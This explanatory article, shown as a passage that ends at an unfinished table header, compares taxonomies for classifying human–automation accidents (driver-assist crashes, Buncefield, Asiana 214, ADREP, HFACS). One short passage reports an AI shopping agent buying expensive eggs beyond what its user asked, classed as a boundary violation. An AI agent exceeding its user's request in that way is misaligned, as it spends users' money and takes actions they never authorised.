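# Standard taxonomies of human–AI failure: classifying accidents so that domains can be compared

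## What a failure taxonomy is and why a common one is wanted

A failure taxonomy is a set of categories, with rules for assigning them, that investigators and researchers use to sort accidents and incidents or their causes. Aviation authorities, process-plant regulators, road-safety agencies and the curators of AI incident databases each built their own for their own purposes. These taxonomies work well enough within one industry, but their differences make it hard to tell whether people and automated systems fail together in the same ways in a cockpit, a control room and a car.

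Three accidents show the difficulty. On 24 February 2024, a driver in San Antonio, Texas, let his Ford steer and hold its speed on a highway while he looked at the navigation screen, and the car hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, covers the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005, the display showing the petrol level froze while a tank was being filled. Control-room staff usually waited for alarms, but the alarms depended on the frozen reading. The petrol overflowed and formed a cloud that exploded, according to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the joint account of the two British regulators responsible. In July 2013, a pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214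 unintentionally switched off the automatic airspeed control while approaching San Francisco. The crew did not watch the airspeed closely enough, and the Boeing 777 struck a seawall.

In the Ford, Buncefield and Asiana accidents, somebody trusted automation for too long, but a search by heading would not find them together. The Ford crash belongs in a database run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, because someone died and a driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The Competent Authority classed Buncefield as a loss of primary containment, meaning that fuel escaped from its tank. The NTSB titled its Asiana report "Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall".

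### The basic terms

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system, or a person and a system together, goes wrong. A contributing factor is a condition or action that investigators judge to have helped cause an event. The coder is the person or language model that reads the incident report and assigns the categories. A human–AI failure is a breakdown in how a person and an AI system work together. "Human–automation failure" is a broader term that also covers conventional automation, such as Buncefield's tank gauge.

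Over-reliance is one of three failure modes that recur when people supervise machines. It means trusting automation beyond what it can do, so that people check or intervene late or not at all. The San Antonio driver is a clear case. His car warned him twice in the last half-minute to look at the road, and he looked at it for about one of the final five seconds. The NTSB found evidence that he understood the system's limits, so ignorance of them does not explain the crash.

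Mode confusion means believing that the automation is in one state when it is in another. Asiana 214 is an aviation example. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the contributing factors listed by investigators included a complicated autothrottle and autopilot that Boeing's documentation and the airline's training described inadequately, which made "mode error" more likely.

Passive monitoring means nominally supervising an automated system while disengaged from it. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes before a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, and in that time it detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

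These terms overlap. The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it is not designed, and adds that other writers call this misuse or automation bias. By that definition, the passive monitor is one kind of over-reliant driver. *Risk Perception in Complex Systems* (Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan, 2025), which calls for standard taxonomies of human–AI failure, counts passive monitoring and over-reliance as separate types. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the Tesla driver in a third category, "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency", which also includes a teenager who grew attached to a companion chatbot.

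AI failures are harder to classify than failures of conventional automation. An engineer sets the level at which a tank alarm sounds, and it sounds at that level every time unless it breaks. An AI system gets its behaviour from training. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) warn that such systems can evolve as they learn and produce outputs that vary. A coder then has no fixed specification for judging whether an output is a malfunction. Opacity is another difficulty. Wen and colleagues found that many accident reports on automated vehicles did not explicitly explain how the system had interpreted the hazard, so a coder can often record that the system failed but has to guess why.

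An autothrottle has a limited number of modes, which a crew can learn. Someone who gives an AI agent (a system that acts toward a goal its user has set) an open-ended task in ordinary language has no such list to learn. When one journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues classify this as a "boundary violation" rather than mode confusion, because the agent did more than its user had asked. They point out that older research on supervising automation dealt with trained operators of fixed-function machines.

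Even the definition of AI is unsettled. Bach and colleagues cite a British Standards Institution document that lists eight definitions from national and international bodies. Any count of "AI accidents" depends on which definition the person counting uses.

### Four things a category can refer to

Much of the disagreement between taxonomies arises because they classify different things. A category can refer to a person's act, an underlying cause, a breakdown in the interaction between person and system, or the resulting harm. According to Wang and colleagues, human-factors researchers sort failures by the structure of the person's action, some robotics researchers by where the fault originated, and one line of AI research by harm. Wang and colleagues base their own categories on what happened between the agent and the people around it.

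All four labels can apply to one event. In San Antonio the driver neither braked nor steered, which is an act. The car's automation, including its automatic emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the stationary Honda, an underlying weakness that the NTSB counts as a contributing factor. The driver relied too heavily on the hands-free system, which is a failure of interaction. The Honda's driver died, which is the harm. A database that allowed only one label per event would lose the other three, and if two databases each kept a different label, the same crash would look like two different kinds of accident.

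The same four questions can be put to the other two accidents.

| What the category refers to | San Antonio, 2024 | Buncefield, 2005 | Asiana 214, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's act | No braking or steering | No one stopped the filling | Unintended switching-off of airspeed control; late decision to abandon the landing |
| Underlying cause | Automation unable to detect a stationary car | Sticking gauge; backup switch without its padlock | Complex autothrottle, inadequately described in manuals and training |
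| Breakdown in interaction | Over-reliance on hands-free driving | Staff waiting for alarms that a frozen gauge could not trigger | Reliance on automation; probable mode confusion |
| Harm | One death, one minor injury | Over 40 people injured; a five-day fire | Aircraft hit a seawall and lost its tail |

The three accidents have little in common in their acts, causes and harms. They are similar only in the interaction row, which is a good reason to compare domains at that level. That row also needs the most interpretation. An investigator can read braking from a recorder and count the injured, but identifying reliance means judging what somebody was thinking. The NTSB made that judgement for Asiana 214, naming automation reliance alongside expectancy, workload and fatigue. For Buncefield, the Competent Authority describes a practice of "working to alarms", and calling that over-reliance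 is the coder's own inference. The inference would be fair, since the gauge had been sticking on and off since August, but another coder might blame maintenance.

A label for the machine's fault also does not predict the label for the human's act. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe an invented air-traffic tool that recommends landing sequences the controller cannot understand. One controller might ignore the tool, which they call disuse, while another might follow its advice without understanding it, which they call misuse. The machine's fault is the same in both cases, but a taxonomy of human acts would classify the two outcomes as opposites.

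### Why researchers want common categories

The simplest reason for a common taxonomy is that serious accidents of any one kind are rare. Ford reported 35 qualifying driver-assistance crashes to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. Nobody can learn much about the pattern of over-reliance from three crashes. Pooling records helps even within a single field. Wang and colleagues took small samples of agent incidents from two public AI databases, 20 from one and 16 from the other, and found only six incidents in both, so either database alone would have missed many. But a pooled count of over-reliance is useful only if the contributors define over-reliance the same way.

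Regulators also need figures they can compare. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably does not reflect the full extent of driver-assistance crashes, partly because manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes and how many they report. In 2017 it had recommended that NHTSA set a standard reporting format and require manufacturers to report the miles driven with these systems switched on. Those miles measure exposure, the amount of activity in which crashes could have happened, and are needed to turn crash counts into rates. The board closed that recommendation in 2026, judging NHTSA's response unacceptable. The replacement recommendation specifies what cars should record about the automation's status, alerts and faults, but its minimum list does not include mileage. Regulators cannot yet compare carmakers reliably, so comparisons between cars and other domains, such as chemical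 plants, are still some way off.

Designers want to know whether a fix that works in one industry will work in another. Wen and colleagues suggest that vehicles use fixed fallback rules, as process plants do, for situations that a learned model handles badly, and that plants combine several kinds of sensor, as vehicles do. These are proposals, which they say need simulation and testing with human operators. Buncefield is a reason for caution about fixed fallbacks. The tank had an independent switch meant to shut off the flow at a set height, but it did nothing because the maintenance contractor had not fitted a padlock that held its lever in the working position. The contractor's staff seem to have thought that the padlock was there to prevent tampering. To find out whether fallbacks do better in cars, researchers would have to count the same kind of failure before and after the change in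 both industries, which requires a shared category.

### Borrowing another industry's accidents: a NASA proposal

Common categories might matter most to industries with almost no accidents of their own to study. An engineer designing a system in which a few people supervise many drones has few past failures to consult, and the usual methods for predicting human error rely on experts and on detailed task descriptions that do not exist early in a design. In *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, NASA researchers Irshad and Walsh (2024) propose that designers use other industries' incident reports instead, because they observe that people make mistakes for similar reasons everywhere. Analysts have already adapted HEART, an established method for estimating human error, from industrial settings to air traffic control, nuclear power, railways and shipping with only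 minor changes.

The researchers tried the idea on 3,826 usable aviation records and 2,979 railway ones. Language-model software grouped records that shared phrases, producing 260 topics for aviation and 208 for rail. The researchers interpreted each topic, discarded those that were unclear or unrelated to operator error, such as bird strikes, and merged the rest into 25 aviation themes and 20 railway themes. For each theme, they then entered questions, such as what leads drivers to disregard warnings, into a search tool that matches by meaning, and read the top results to find the conditions behind the error.

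Irshad and Walsh identified fourteen human errors in aviation and nine on the railways. Three were common to both: failing to follow operating procedure, failing to maintain speed, and misreading a signal (which they call "misrepresenting"). Inattention, behind misread signals, was the only condition that appeared in both industries' reports for the same error. Irshad and Walsh nevertheless judged that all the conditions behind the three shared errors could apply in either industry. They also judged that four of the six errors found only in rail could apply to aviation, and three of the eleven found only in aviation could apply to rail.

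The matches between rail and aviation are encouraging for a designer who wants a longer list of things to worry about. A railway engineer automating route planning, for example, would learn that poor training and a confusing interface can lead staff to distrust an automated system and stop using it, the reverse of over-reliance, and could write requirements against both. The matches are much weaker evidence that the two industries fail alike, because they depend on wording. Irshad and Walsh kept their categories abstract so that they could compare them, and acknowledge that the number of errors changes with the level of abstraction. They applied "poor signalling" to aviation by reinterpreting it as air traffic control giving poor information. The aviation records also contained less about causes, so the researchers filled some in, counting high workload as a condition whenever an accident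 happened during a busy phase such as landing. They acknowledge that every step requires engineering judgement, and they name self-driving-car reports as the next material to try.

A designer can live with those liberties, because a hazard that turns out not to apply only wastes some effort. Someone comparing industries cannot, because a claim such as "over-reliance is twice as common in one industry as in another" needs four conditions to hold. The events have to be comparable, which they aren't if one industry counts deaths and the other counts every near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The categories have to mean the same thing, and "over-reliance" fails this test because the NTSB and Wen and colleagues use it differently. Coders have to apply the categories consistently, or an apparent difference between industries may come from differences between coders. Where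 two taxonomies differ, somebody also has to write a table, called a crosswalk, showing how each category in one corresponds to the categories in the other. A single scheme built for both industries from the start, as the SHIELD taxonomy was for aviation and shipping, avoids the need for a crosswalk.

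## A comparison of sixty process-plant and automated-vehicle accidents

Irshad and Walsh compared which errors occur in two industries. In July 2025, Wen and colleagues went further and compared, in one table, how often each failure occurs in process plants and automated vehicles. As process-safety researchers who expect AI to enter plant control, they wanted to draw lessons for process plants from vehicles, where AI arrived earlier. They knew of no previous systematic comparison of the two.

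### How the researchers turned reports into data

Wen and colleagues collected 70 investigation reports, half from the NTSB and half from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidental chemical releases that cause death, injury or significant damage. They used five reports from each agency to develop a data-extraction tool and compared the remaining 30 plant cases and 30 vehicle cases. Each report had to describe the sequence of events, the instruments and what people did, and name root causes or contributing factors.

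The researchers filled in the same 20-field template for every report. Five fields hold basic details such as the date. Ten cover what triggered the hazard, which sensors were present, how long detection took, and how the system responded. The last five cover the type of failure, the person's role, whether their intervention worked, the outcome, and any weaknesses in the design.

A custom version of ChatGPT, built on GPT-4o and named Accident Insight Extractor, produced the first draft of each record. The researchers ran it on the ten development reports, looked for discrepancies and adjusted its instructions before using it on the other 60. The first author did all the extraction and standardised the terms, and the team checked the output against the original reports. The two co-authors verified that the fields were aligned and gave feedback. Nobody coded the reports blind, and the paper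 gives no agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa, so readers cannot tell how many labels an independent coder would have changed.

The paper also does not report how accurate the tool was before people corrected it. It treats the usual measures, precision and recall, as "not applicable" because the reports vary so much as narratives. Other studies have scored language models on accident narratives. In *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset of construction accidents, one model scored 76.1% at finding behavioural causes on a keyword measure but only 38.6% when it had to extract the exact wording. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) scored six models against the official codes for 4,194 fatal crashes. The best reached a kappa of only 0.275, largely because the models often declined to choose a code from very short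 police narratives. In the sixty-accident study, the manual checks may well have caught most of the tool's mistakes, but the paper does not report how many.

### Which accidents are in the sample

The paper describes its sampling in two ways. In one passage, the plant cases are the 30 most recent final CSB reports. In another, the researchers drew cases by stratified random sampling, using automation level, failure type and diversity of causes as the strata. The difference matters because the study counts failure types. If the researchers chose cases to include a variety of failure types, their choices partly determined the percentages, and a rare type such as mode confusion could look more common than it is.

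The vehicle cases are also hard to trace. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists six crashes, but the board finished two of those investigations, into the Ford crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, only in 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* adds two completed cases, a shuttle in Las Vegas and an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The board had therefore finished six investigations by the study's cut-off in May 2025, while Wen and colleagues have 30 vehicle cases. Only one of the six, Tempe, involved a pedestrian, yet the study counts ten cases triggered by pedestrians or cyclists.

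The paper does not list its cases, so any explanation of the gap is a guess. It may have used a broader definition. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* mentions "many crashes" of vehicles "equipped with" automation features, which the drivers need not have been using. If some of the 30 cases are like that, it is hard to see how a coder could find over-reliance in them.

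### The results

The paper reports percentages. With 30 cases on each side they convert exactly into numbers of accidents, given here in brackets.

| Failure type | The paper's description | Process plants | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Procedural or operational mistake | 26.7% (8) | 20.0% (6) |
| Over-reliance on automation | Delay due to trust in automation | 20.0% (6) | 30.0% (9) |
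| Passive monitoring | Fatigue or disengagement | 16.7% (5) | 36.7% (11) |
| Mode confusion | Misunderstanding the automation's state | 13.3% (4) | 10.0% (3) |
| Maintenance or inspection | Delayed or missed inspection | 23.3% (7) | 3.3% (1) |

Wen and colleagues add up the first four rows and conclude that human-related failures account for 76.7% of the plant cases and 96.7% of the vehicle cases. They also classify each case by what the person was there to do and whether that person's intervention helped.

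| | Process plants | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| **Person's role** | | |
| Operating the system | 40.0% (12) | 10.0% (3) |
| Supervising it | 23.3% (7) | 53.3% (16) |
| Maintaining it | 30.0% (9) | 10.0% (3) |
| Emergency override | 6.7% (2) | 26.7% (8) |
| **Person's intervention** | | |
| Fully effective | 6.7% (2) | 13.3% (4) |
| Partly effective | 10.0% (3) | 20.0% (6) |
| Ineffective | 83.3% (25) | 66.7% (20) |

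According to the paper, plant operators have the authority to act but too much information, while people in automated vehicles have less authority and must react suddenly to something uncertain. Hazards in plants mostly began inside the system, with worn equipment, drifting instruments or reactive chemicals, whereas those on the road mostly came from outside. Besides the ten pedestrian and cyclist cases, the paper counts seven involving other vehicles' unpredictable behaviour and five in which the sensors misread the scene.

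### What thirty cases on each side can show

Mode confusion accounts for four plant accidents and three vehicle accidents. Wen and colleagues take the similar percentages as a sign of a "comparable cognitive vulnerability", but relabelling one plant case would make the counts equal, and relabelling two would reverse their order. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer in plants to 20 points more, so the true rates could be alike or far apart.

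The gap is much larger for passive monitoring, with 11 vehicle cases against 5 plant cases, a difference of 20 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.367 × 0.633/30 + 0.167 × 0.833/30), or about 11 points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side runs from about −2 to 42 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one. The evidence for the maintenance gap, seven cases against one, is a little stronger, with an interval of about 4 to 36 points, although this formula is unreliable when a count is as low as one.

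These intervals account only for chance and wrongly treat the reports as random samples of accidents. Wang and colleagues coded 695 AI incidents, more than ten times as many cases as Wen and colleagues had, but drew no conclusions from differences between their counts, because the counts depend on which failures became public.

Passive monitoring may have been more common in the vehicle cases simply because more of them involved a person assigned to monitor. Only someone who is supposed to be monitoring can do it passively, and the table of roles shows that someone had a supervisory role in 16 vehicle cases and 7 plant cases. The paper does not break down failure types by role, but if every passive monitor was a supervisor, the rates among supervisors were similar, at 11 of 16 (69%) for vehicles and 5 of 7 (71%) for plants.

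The study compares human–automation failure in two industries and cannot isolate what AI adds. The paper acknowledges that the plants used conventional automation, and it "extrapolates" from them to problems that AI might bring. Plants and cars also differ in many other ways that could explain a gap between the two columns. Plant staff, unlike most drivers, are trained for the work, and separate agencies with their own reporting habits wrote the two sets of reports.

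### Why accident reports make intervention look hopeless

People fully prevented the harm in only two plant cases and four vehicle cases. But accident reports tend to leave out successful interventions. If an operator shuts the right valve in time, there is usually no death, injury or serious damage for the CSB to investigate. Suppose operators faced 1,000 dangerous faults and dealt with 970 of them. Only the other 30 would lead to reports, and anyone reading those would conclude that intervention almost never works, even though it worked 97% of the time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge in passing that their success rates come from accident reports, but still conclude that intervention has low effectiveness in both domains.

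Aviation researchers have tried to estimate what accident data leave out. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), cites a finding that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights, and adds that they mostly recover without trouble. The report compares accident data to the wartime records of bullet holes in Allied aircraft that had returned from missions. Abraham Wald realised that the armour belonged where these aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Analysts had first thought of putting it where the holes clustered. Accident investigators have the opposite gap in their evidence, since they study the losses and rarely the safe returns.

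*The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), from the US pilots' union ALPA, gives a larger number. It estimates that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. It starts with about 629,000 safe jet flights per accident between 2007 and 2016, takes a fifth of those (about 126,000), and divides by 0.8 on the assumption that human error contributes to 80% of accidents. A pilots' union has an interest in a high figure, and many of the malfunctions would presumably not have caused a crash even if the crew had done nothing. But if only one in a thousand would have, successful interventions would still outnumber the accidents by more than 100 to 1. The study of sixty accidents has no comparable figure for plants or cars because it doesn't measure exposure.

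An intervention can also be classed as "ineffective" when the person had little chance of preventing the accident. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* covers the Tempe crash of March 2018, in which Uber's system detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her. The system's design ruled out emergency braking and left the operator to prevent a collision. The operator was distracted by her phone, looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Wen and colleagues similarly blame failed interventions on interfaces, late cues and incomplete understanding more than on incompetence, but their table does not separate these causes.

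### Five labels, one per accident

The failure types overlap, but each column of the failure table adds up to 100%, which implies that every accident got exactly one label. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, an account of a fatal Tesla crash in Delray Beach, Florida, the probable cause includes the driver's "inattention due to overreliance on automation". This describes both passive monitoring and over-reliance, so a coder who can give only one label must leave one out. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB says that complacency about automation can lead drivers to disengage, so one type can cause the other.

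If coders cannot reliably separate the two types, it is safer to merge them. Together they account for 11 plant cases and 20 vehicle cases, a gap of 30 percentage points with a rough interval of 6 to 54. The combined figure supports a difference between the samples that neither row supports alone, but if the rows are merged after seeing the results, that difference should be treated as a hypothesis to test on new cases.

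"Human error" overlaps with the other types, since failing to watch the road and skipping an inspection are both human errors. The row probably collects whatever mistakes fit nowhere else. A more serious problem is that the list has no type for a failure of the machine, its design or the company's management. A coder who thinks the sensors were mainly to blame has nowhere to put the case, even though the authors count five vehicle accidents in which the sensors misread the scene. Four of the five types describe people at the controls and the fifth describes maintenance, so a high total for human-related failure was close to inevitable. The 96.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that people, rather than the vehicles, were the main problem.

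The sample record in the paper's appendix shows how much an accident's labels could change between the report and the table. The record omits the company's name, but the details match the CSB's *Chemical Reaction, Hydrogen Release, Explosion, and Fire at AB Specialty Silicones* (2021). In May 2019, an operator in Waukegan, Illinois, who was mixing a batch by hand, pumped in the wrong chemical from a drum that looked like the right one. The mixture gave off hydrogen, which exploded and killed four employees. The record labels this a "response failure" and a "perception failure". Neither label is among the five in the table, which allows only one per accident. Somebody must have converted one set of labels into the other, but the paper gives no rules for the conversion.

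The accident also fits the five types badly. The building had no gas detector for anyone to trust, watch or misread, so "human error" is the nearest match. The CSB instead attributed the accident to the company's hazard analysis, its storage of incompatible chemicals, a failed checking procedure, a weak safety culture and the lack of a system for managing process safety. In *From Reports to Insights*, Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026) kept more of this kind of detail when they coded 81 other CSB incidents. They gave each incident one primary factor and as many secondary factors as applied. Safety culture and hazard analysis appeared only as secondary factors, so allowing one label per incident would have left both out of the results.

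### What the study establishes

Some of the paper's conclusions need much less evidence than its percentages do. Showing that over-reliance, passive monitoring and mode confusion occur both in plants and on the road takes only a few clear cases of each in each setting, and the study reports at least three. A small or lopsided sample does not undermine that claim, though mislabelled cases could. Separate evidence of over-reliance on the road comes from the NTSB, which examined it in all four partial-automation crashes whose investigations it had finished by the study's cut-off. The NTSB (2026) later found that over-reliance had contributed to both Ford crashes.

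Wen and colleagues also showed that researchers can fit reports from two agencies into one template, and they released the extraction tool so that others can repeat or change the exercise. Anyone who does so will have to decide, as Wen and colleagues did, how to classify a driver who both trusts the car and stops watching, or an explosion that began with a mistaken drum and years of poor hazard analysis. They write that interaction failures "demand a refined classification framework", and standard taxonomies of human–AI failure come first among their four proposals for future research. They point to nuclear operations, aviation and healthcare, where research on how people work with automation goes back much further.

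## How aviation classifies accidents and human error

The sixty-accident study gave each accident one label to cover the event, the person's mistake and the cause. Aviation uses separate sets of categories. Governments use one to record what happened to an aircraft, and human-factors specialists use another, such as the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), to record why people acted as they did. Both allow several labels per accident, but neither has a category well suited to automation that works as designed and still misleads the people using it.

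### Who has to file a record

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, requires governments to report accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, keeps their reports in ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting), a system made up of a taxonomy and a database.

ICAO's training slides *E2 & Annex 13 Reporting* (2026) set out who must report an accident and to whom. The country where an accident happens notifies the countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture, as well as ICAO if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg or is a turbojet. The country running the investigation sends a preliminary report within 30 days, a step ICAO plans to drop, and a coded "data report" once the investigation is over. For Asiana 214, the United States therefore had to notify ICAO and South Korea, where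 the airline was based and the aircraft was registered. For incidents that fall short of an accident, ICAO requires data reports only on aircraft above 5,700 kg, so a near miss in a small aircraft need not reach the world database.

A 2014 European regulation makes it compulsory to report a long list of incidents, and national authorities code them in ECCAIRS, the software that ICAO also uses for ADREP. The ECCAIRS taxonomy includes all of ADREP's and adds to it. *ECCAIRS Coding guidelines* (2024), from ULC, the Polish aviation authority, translates the legal list into codes line by line. For wrong or contaminated fuel, the coder chooses among several event types, such as a contaminated storage tank or the loading of the wrong fuel, but problems with "aircraft preparation" in general have no matching event type.

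According to ICAO's *Introduction to ECCAIRS 2* (2026), ICAO has moved more than 45,000 records into a rebuilt version of the software. Countries can file reports through it for free, but a country that wants its own database pays between €10,000 and €183,000 a year. ICAO also acknowledges that many countries do not fully comply with their reporting duties. A country may therefore have few accidents in the database because it files few reports, not because it is safe.

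### What a record contains

An ADREP record consists of entities, attributes and values. An entity is something involved in the event, such as an aircraft or an aerodrome. An attribute is a feature of the entity that the coder records, and a value is one of the permitted entries for an attribute. In ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation Data Definition Standard*, for example, "occurrence category" is attribute 430, and its value 24 means a problem with the aerodrome.

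ICAO's *Taxonomy / Using E2* (2026) explains how coders fill in the main fields. The occurrence class gives the severity (accident, serious incident or incident), and the occurrence category gives the type. Coders then list the events and attach each one to an entity. They put whatever led to a crash before the crash itself, or enter "Unknown" there if nobody knows what led to it. Event types come at four levels of detail, so a coder with little information can pick a broad one.

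ADREP also has fields for explanatory factors, each of which records a subject, how it was involved, and the person or organisation concerned. ICAO takes the subjects from the SHELL model, a standard way of describing a person at work in relation to software, hardware, the environment and other people. Some subjects concern the fit between people and the systems that support them, so an investigator who thinks a cockpit display confused a pilot can record that, but only in these fields.

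A joint team from ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a body of government and industry leaders, wrote the occurrence categories. CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) lists 36 of them, although ICAO's slides list 37. Each has a code, a definition and notes on its use. They include bird strikes, fuel problems and "controlled flight into terrain", in which an aircraft hits the ground with no sign that the crew had lost control. Coders can choose as many categories as apply, so if an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, the accident counts under both.

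The list of event categories grows as new kinds of event occur. *Analysis of reporting systems in safety critical domains* (Save, Pozzi and colleagues, 2021) calls such taxonomies "epidemiological", and a plainer term is event-driven. They cover many kinds of event, but they can become so large that two people classify the same event differently, and every new category disturbs long-term trends. The CAST/ICAO scheme once counted bird strikes as "other", and it counted passengers' medical emergencies as cabin safety events until October 2013, when the team created a medical category. A change in cabin safety figures between 2012 and 2014 would therefore be partly due to the new category. Australia's investigators try to limit this growth. According to ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*, their scheme broadly follows ADREP and includes a category only if the event is reported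 often or is rare but important.

The CAST/ICAO team also wrote a "positive taxonomy" of factors that stop incidents from becoming accidents. Accident data mostly omit these factors. Geuther and Ancel, in *An Analysis of the Role of Safety Nets*, used the taxonomy to search voluntary US incident reports from 2015, and narrowed 5,971 reports to 445 in which the incident ended well. Only 24 of the 445 credited human skills, such as teamwork, without also crediting warning equipment. But this is weak evidence that equipment prevents most of these accidents, because the search terms included the names of warning systems.

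### What happened to Asiana 214

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the sequence of events that a coder would work from. About 14 nautical miles from the runway, the Boeing 777 was slightly above the normal glidepath. Air traffic control told the crew to keep to 180 knots until five miles out. The crew managed the descent badly, and at five miles the aircraft was much too high. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the automation began a climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor the observer behind them noticed the mode change.

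At 500 feet the aircraft was at the right speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing fast. The engines were idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed to descend at about 700. The NTSB concluded that the crew should have abandoned the landing then. They realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured.

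The class is plainly "accident". The categories take more thought, because the usage notes contain many exclusions.

| CAST/ICAO category | Does it fit Asiana 214? |
|---|---|
| Undershoot/overshoot | Yes. The aircraft came down short of the runway. |
| Controlled flight into terrain | No. The notes send undershoots to the category above. |
| Collision with obstacle on landing | Doubtful. Walls count, but only if the crew knew where the wall was and misjudged the clearance. |
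| Loss of control in flight | Doubtful. The aircraft left its intended path, but the NTSB does not describe a loss of control before impact. |
| Runway excursion | Yes. The wreck slid and spun off the runway. |
| Post-impact fire | Yes. Fire started in the separated right engine and spread to the fuselage. |
| Cabin safety | Yes. Two escape slides inflated inside the cabin. |
| Aerodrome | Yes. The notes include rescue services, and an officer without airport firefighting training led the fire attack. |
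| System failure (other than engines) | No. The autothrottle did what its designers intended. |

These labels give a fair account of the crash but omit the automation. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that the NTSB found no failure of the structure, engines or systems had contributed. Anyone searching the world database for automation accidents by occurrence category would miss Asiana 214, unless they also searched the explanatory factors and the coder had filled those in.

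The aviation safety site SKYbrary coded the accident in its own scheme. *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* gives it four labels: airworthiness, fire, human factors and loss of control. None of them is for undershoot. SKYbrary's summary places the loss of control after the tail had broken off, whereas the CAST/ICAO category covers only control lost in the air. The two schemes would therefore produce different totals for "loss of control" even if the coders agreed on every fact.

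### How HFACS sorts human error

The occurrence categories do not explain the crew's behaviour, and HFACS was a response to that gap. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, cite estimates that human error plays some part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents. They complained that most accident databases were not based on a theory of human error, so analysts could not use them to choose remedies. HFACS is therefore a model-based taxonomy, meaning its categories come from a theory of human performance or of accidents.

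The theory is James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of 1990. Reason, a psychologist whose original work concerned nuclear power plant operators, pictured an organisation's defences as slices of cheese, each with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a pilot's mistake just before the crash. Others are latent failures, such as poor training, which may go unnoticed for years. Shappell and Wiegmann admired the model but objected that it never defined the holes. They defined the holes using more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined the categories with data from the US Army, the Air Force, the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Their 2000 version had 17 categories, and they later expanded it to 19.

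The tier nearest the accident, unsafe acts, has five categories. A skill-based error is a slip in something well practised, such as missing a checklist item or failing to scan the instruments. In a decision error, the person carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation. A perceptual error is a mistaken response to a misleading sensation, as when a pilot approaching over dark terrain at night feels higher than the aircraft is and flies into the ground. The other two categories are violations, which differ from errors because the person knowingly breaks a rule. A routine violation is a habit that those in charge tolerate, like driving slightly over the speed limit, and an exceptional violation is an isolated breach that nobody condones.

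The next tier, preconditions, consists of circumstances that make an unsafe act more likely. Three of the seven concern the operator's condition: adverse mental states such as distraction or complacency, adverse physiological states such as illness, and physical or mental limitations. Two more are crew resource mismanagement, which means poor coordination, and poor personal readiness, which means arriving unfit for work, for example without enough rest. The last two, added later, are the physical environment, such as weather, and the technological environment, which includes the design of controls, displays, checklists and automation.

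Unsafe supervision has four categories. Inadequate supervision covers failures to train or guide people. Planned inappropriate operations covers schedules and pairings that put a crew at risk, such as a domineering captain with a timid junior. The other two are failure to correct a known problem and supervisory violations, in which supervisors break the rules.

The top tier, organisational influences, has three categories. Resource management covers how senior managers allocate staff, money and equipment. Organisational climate covers structure, policy and culture. Operational process covers procedures, work schedules, time pressure and oversight. Shappell and Wiegmann thought that investigators often missed failures at this level because they had no clear framework for finding them.

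### Why the Asiana crew acted as they did

The NTSB did not use HFACS in its findings on Asiana 214, so a coder has to translate them into its categories. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) adds details relevant to the upper tiers. The pilot flying was training as a 777 captain. The pilot monitoring him was an experienced captain on his first flight as an instructor, and had never practised supervising a trainee in airline service while a senior instructor watched. Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights.

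| NTSB finding | Best HFACS category | Another defensible choice |
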